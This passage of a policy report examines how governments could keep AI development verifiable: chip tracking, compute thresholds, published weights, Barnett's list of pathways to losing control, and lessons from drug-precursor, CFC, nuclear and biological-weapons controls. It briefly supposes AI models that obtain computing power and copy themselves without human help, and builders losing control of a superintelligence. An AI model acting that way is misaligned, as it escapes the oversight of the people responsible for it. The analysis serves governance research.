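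Barnett lists several possible responses. Governments could cap the memory of unsupervised clusters, lower the number of chips they may contain, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. He warns that a competent adversary might evade detection by the internet providers. The first three responses enlarge the supervised population, and the third adds an industry unrelated to chips.

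A large distributed training run needs many sites, and often many people, any of whom could report it to the authorities. Better algorithms make such reports less likely, because they reduce the number of sites needed for the same capability and let one owner work alone.

### Once someone has trained the model

So far the capable population has grown gradually, as training gets cheaper. It can also grow suddenly, because running a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold the terabyte of weights in the largest published models, and sixteen leave some memory for the computation. The sixteen-chip line, which makes a prohibited training run take two years, would not stop someone from running a model this size.

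If each H100-equivalent had an H100's memory, the world's stock at the start of 2026 could have held more than a million copies of a model that needs thirteen H100s. Few people own that many, but anyone can rent them, and many published models need only one H100.

A model with published weights can match a new ability soon after it first appears. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months, using less training compute. The leading companies' models are also close in ability. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was only four or five months behind the first. If any company in such a group publishes its weights, the public gets close to the best available ability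 within months. Better algorithms would take more than a year to bring the same ability within reach of someone training on 16 chips, even if efficiency improved sixtyfold a year.

For this reason Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of what he calls catastrophically dangerous models. His definition includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A published model that passed every safety test could therefore still count as catastrophically dangerous if outsiders could retrain it.

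If such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor inference too. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. Either way, they would have to supervise every cluster large enough to run the model, including very small ones. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few others, the authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further.

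Barnett also considers models that could obtain computing power and copy themselves without human help. If such models existed, a count of capable people and firms would miss some of the actors that matter. He cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

### Barnett's closing window

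Barnett's *The Closing Window* includes these developments in a list of 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each pathway would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
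| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods and heavier use of inference | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that acts autonomously | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

All five pathways in the first column involve information. A government can seize chips or change its policy, but it cannot find every copy of a file or make people forget a training method. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he gives no dates or probabilities.

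A reversible pathway can still do permanent damage. For example, states that refuse international verification can later accept it, but Barnett says their refusal may lead directly to the development of a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to undo. Similarly, if research restrictions fail for a few years, a government can strengthen them, but it will not undo the efficiency gains that researchers published in the meantime. Barnett thinks any attempt to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

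He admits that no one can identify the point of no return on any of these pathways. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before training a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Governments may recognise the point only after they have passed it. He therefore recommends acting early, with measures he considers a small burden compared with a halt, such as tracking chips, offering small buyers cloud access instead of hardware, and keeping chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.

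No observation could count against this argument by showing that it was too early to act, so it would have been equally persuasive five years ago and will be in five years' time. Barnett's best answer is that starting too late is a worse mistake than starting too early. A government that starts tracking chips too early pays for a register it does not yet need, and can close it. If it starts too late, it may have to search for clusters of 16 chips or fewer, whose owners had no reason to keep records when they bought the chips.

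## Historical cases: drug precursors, ozone-depleting gases, nuclear material and biological weapons

Governments have regulated other dangerous products for decades, and the results show how long control over a few suppliers can last. They control methamphetamine, ozone-depleting gases and nuclear weapons largely by regulating materials at the sites where companies make or store them. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids a purpose, much as a capability ban does. The cases differ in how many actors officials supervised, what enforcement cost, how violations were discovered and whether supply moved elsewhere.

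### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

Methamphetamine is an illegal stimulant that people can make in a small laboratory. In the 1990s American makers depended on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that producing these two chemicals requires a complex industrial process, so few companies make them.

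In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) moved against companies that supplied traffickers. The DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States* reports that agents seized more than 25 tonnes of the two chemicals from three companies between May and December. One manufacturer's records showed that it bought about 191 tonnes in the 17 months to the end of May 1995, most of which reached traffickers as tablets. At that rate, 25 tonnes was little more than two months of that manufacturer's purchases, so ending the sales probably mattered more than the seizures.

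*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used data from California to compare the drug market before and after the interruption (Pollack, *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*). Marginal Revolution's post, also titled *The War on Drugs* (2009), notes that the study relied almost entirely on laying out the data, with little theory or statistical modelling.

| Measure | Change after the interruption | Recovery |
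|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 per cent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35 per cent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 per cent | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

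Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

The change was so abrupt that the loss of supply is its most likely cause. The recovery is harder to interpret. Dobkin and colleagues later warned that comparisons over time give limited evidence of how long an effect lasts, because the drug market or national policy may also have changed. Still, the 2009 paper called the operation quite possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. It attributed this success to the highly concentrated market for the ingredients, but even so the disruption lasted no more than about a year and a half.

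Methamphetamine makers had been finding ways around ingredient controls since 1988. That year Congress regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine powders but exempted tablets, under strong pressure from the companies that sold them. Within a month, investigators found ephedrine tablets at an illegal laboratory. Congress closed the gap for ephedrine in 1993 but left pseudoephedrine tablets unregulated. Laws passed in 1996 and 2000 limited larger sales but exempted blister packs. According to Dobkin and colleagues, each federal measure led makers to switch to a source that was still unregulated.

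Lawmakers responded by gradually extending regulation to retail sales. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy. Most also required identification, and 24 made shops keep a logbook of purchasers. Rules that had first applied to bulk chemical dealers now covered every pharmacy that sold a decongestant, and much of the burden fell on shops and people with colds.

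Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that already had a law with those that did not. They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent but domestic production by only about 25 per cent, because most of the laboratories that closed were small. They found no rise in price after adjusting for quality, and no significant change in use as measured by workplace and hospital drug tests. They conclude that users got methamphetamine from outside their state.

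Much of the methamphetamine came from Mexico, where makers had switched to phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), a starting material that requires no ephedrine. By 2010 most of the methamphetamine in the United States was made from P2P, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*. Between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66, and average purity rose from 56 to 92 per cent.

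Those price and purity figures come from *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, which attributes a 56 per cent fall in American production between 2010 and 2015 to the bans on ingredients. But according to the DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment*, American laboratories disappeared because they could not match the quantity or quality of Mexican production. On either account, the American controls did not leave users short of the drug.

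When some P2P ingredients came under international control, traffickers in some countries went back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reports that these two chemicals made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine ingredients authorities seized in 2024. P2P chemicals still dominate in North America. Authorities therefore have to keep controlling the ingredients of one recipe after makers have switched to another.

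### Ozone-depleting gases

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, in refrigerators, spray cans and solvents. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end CFC production for most uses. Chemical companies made CFCs in large plants, so a government could regulate its few producers instead of inspecting people's refrigerators. Developed countries had until 1996 to end production and developing countries had until 2010, according to *Optical Sensor for Real-Time Detection of Trichlorofluoromethane*.

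The difference between the two deadlines encouraged smuggling in the 1990s. People in rich countries still owned refrigerators and air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and factories in developing countries could still make them legally. Customs officers had to distinguish illegal shipments from legal ones, as export control officers now do with chips.

A more serious violation came to light through measurements of the air. Scientists can estimate how much CFC-11, one of the most common of these gases, the whole world releases in a year from

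*E* = Δ*M* + *M*/*T*

where *E* is the year's emissions, *M* is the amount in the atmosphere, Δ*M* is the change in that amount over the year and *T* is the average number of years the gas survives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the atmosphere holds 1,000 units and *T* is 50 years. About 20 units should disappear each year. If scientists observe a fall of only 10, someone must have released the other 10.

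Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that CFC-11 emissions had risen, although governments had reported almost no production since 2010. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes around 60 per cent of the global increase to that region. The region also released more CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, two chemicals involved in making CFC-11, which suggests that factories there may have been making the gas as well as using it.

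The check is slow and imprecise. The unexpected emissions began around 2012, about six years before the first paper. Old equipment still leaks gas made before the ban, and *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* explains that uncertainty about these leaks and the gas's lifetime has limited estimates of illegal emissions. In the invented example, a lifetime of 60 years instead of 50 would reduce the estimate from 10 units to less than 7. The treaty also lets companies make CFCs as raw material for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* compares reported production with air measurements and finds signs that some of this output goes unreported.

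Despite these limits, air samples give officials evidence of emissions even when producers lie or are unknown. Sampling also costs no more when there are more factories. AI has no known equivalent. Training a forbidden model releases nothing that outsiders can sample from a distance. Electricity use may reveal a large cluster, but not what the cluster produced.

Discovering the violation late was also tolerable, because illegal CFC-11 does damage in proportion to its quantity, and scientists still see early signs that the ozone layer is recovering. By contrast, it would be of little use to learn of a superintelligence six years after someone built it.

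### Nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, specialised plants to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, through inspections and material accounting known together as safeguards. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks, covering more than 1,300 sites, including places outside the main nuclear facilities.

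Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at such sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per site, or the equivalent of 38 inspectors in the field every day of the year. The agency's full workload is larger, because laboratories and analysts also process what the inspectors bring back.

Judging by these numbers, inspecting large data centres seems feasible. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is no more than the number of sites that nuclear inspectors already visit. They also estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, and inspecting those for 11 days each would take about 8 to 23 times the nuclear inspection effort. It would probably take more, because Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at first.

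But inspecting declared sites is not enough to find a secret programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium while inspectors visited its declared sites. Libya bought enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and publicly gave up its programme in 2003. In both cases, supply moved to places and sellers that inspectors were not watching.

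The agency has had more success with physical traces. The IAEA later told its member states that in 2019 and 2020 its inspectors visited three undeclared locations in Iran and found particles of man-made uranium at each. Iran had tried to clean up the sites, which made verification harder, and either did not answer the agency's questions or gave answers the agency found technically implausible. The particles showed that someone had handled nuclear material there, even though the material was gone. A developer who trains a forbidden model, then moves the file and wipes the computers, may leave no comparable trace.

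Even material that inspectors know about can go unchecked if a government refuses them access. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within one month. On 30 July 2025, after attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the agency reminded Iran that a check of its declared stock was overdue, according to its November report (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors could tell how late the check was because the agency already had an inventory and a deadline.

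For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for only 175 of the 190 states it covers (IAEA, 2025). It says it can no longer draw a conclusion for states that still have an outdated agreement, which was meant for countries with little nuclear material and limits what inspectors can do.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had 187 member states by September 2024, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introduction to the treaty. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological weapons, and must also forbid these activities within their territory. The convention therefore leads to national laws that bind everyone, as a ban on superintelligence would.

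A laboratory may lawfully grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological weapons* points out that the Biological Weapons Convention gives little guidance on when permitted research becomes military. Nuclear agreements, by contrast, list things to destroy or reduce. This difference made the biological work of an American programme harder to define and carry out in the early 1990s, when it was helping former Soviet states dismantle their weapons.

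Nobody inspects laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention, so it supervises no actors and spends nothing on international inspection. Members are encouraged to exchange information voluntarily, but NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, notes that there is no formal system for verifying compliance. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council. Zanders's *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes* calls these instruments rudimentary compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has extensive verification. In practice, each state has had to judge the others' compliance using its own resources, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

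The Soviet Union was one of the three governments holding the treaty's official documents, and it violated the treaty from the start. Around 1972 it began a new weapons programme called Biopreparat, which employed about 60,000 people across the country, according to the Atlantic Council. Western governments were suspicious but got their first detailed account from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

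Large secret projects do not always leak quickly. Tens of thousands of people worked on Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, for about 17 years before an insider described it to the outside world. The Soviet state had unusual power over its scientists, and a private company would have found it harder to keep such a secret. But a secret AI project might need only a few hundred researchers, so far fewer people could defect.

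Defenders of the convention reply that one enormous violation does not make the treaty useless. Cross (2021) argues that almost all countries now accept the norm against using biological weapons, and that only ten remained outside the convention. On this view, the treaty restrained most governments without inspections by making such weapons shameful, and it gave other states a common standard for condemning violators.

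Membership alone is weak evidence for this, since the Soviet Union was also a member. Many governments may also have avoided biological weapons because they are hard to control and can infect the attacker's own troops. Still, a norm could plausibly have discouraged an undecided government, and it cost very little to maintain.

A similar norm might not be enough for superintelligence. A government that secretly makes a biological weapon can still decide not to use it, so the norm against use provides a second barrier if the ban on development fails. People who want to prohibit superintelligence fear that its builders would lose control of it, in which case the builders' reluctance to do harm would not help.

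### What carries over to AI chips

Like ephedrine and enriched uranium, AI chips can be made only in large, specialised plants, which is the feature that made those materials worth regulating. The other similarities are more limited.

| Controlled item | What happens if production stops | Can a holder copy it? | Amount needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephedrine | Makers use up their stocks | No | Falls until the recipe wastes nothing |
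| CFCs | Old equipment keeps leaking | No | Damage depends on the amount released |
| Highly enriched uranium | Existing stocks last indefinitely | No | Changes little |
| Microbes for weapons | Existing samples can still multiply | Yes | A small sample is enough to start |
| AI chips | Existing chips work for several more years | No | Falls every year |
| Trained AI models | Existing copies keep working | Yes | One copy is enough |

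The 1995 operation worked within weeks or months because methamphetamine makers use up ephedrine and must keep buying it. Chips last for years, so a halt in production would leave developers with the computing power they already had. But traffickers could restore supply by switching to a different tablet or recipe, while a country that loses access to advanced chips has to build factories and obtain the machines for them. An AI chokepoint would therefore probably take longer to have an effect than the 1995 operation did, and the effect could last longer than the 18 months that recovery took in California.

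The amount of material a violator needs can also fall as production becomes more efficient. In 2021 DEA chemists determined that Mexican traffickers were recycling the waste from methamphetamine production until nearly all of it had become usable drug. *ONU identifica a México como principal origen de la metanfetamina en Norteamérica* (Cortez, 2026) reports that the United Nations attributed a fall in seizures between 2021 and 2024 to more efficient laboratories and concluded that the traffickers' capacity to produce had not weakened.

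That kind of saving has a limit. If a recipe wastes half of its ingredients, perfect recycling can at most double the output. Nuclear inspectors benefit from a similar limit. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, so their threshold stays useful for decades. No known limit on reducing training compute is close enough to help a regulator. The computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold to tenfold a year, according to the central estimates in the previous section. A regulator who lowers a compute threshold to keep up has to supervise ever smaller sites, much as American drug laws moved from bulk dealers to pharmacy counters.

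The largest difference between AI models and most of these materials is that models can be copied. An illegal shipment of ephedrine makes a limited quantity of drugs, and an illegal CFC factory stops doing further damage when officials close it. Recovering stolen uranium takes it away from the thief, but inspectors who seize a computer with a forbidden model on it cannot know how many other computers hold the same file. Microbes are the most similar to AI models in this respect, because someone with a small sample can grow more.

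Chip controls are therefore most like nuclear safeguards before anyone has trained the forbidden model, when a violator still needs a lot of hardware that inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but warn that advances in AI abilities or development methods could weaken it. Once someone privately held a copy of a forbidden model, officials would face much the same problem as with a microbe, and counting chips would help only if the model needed many chips to run.
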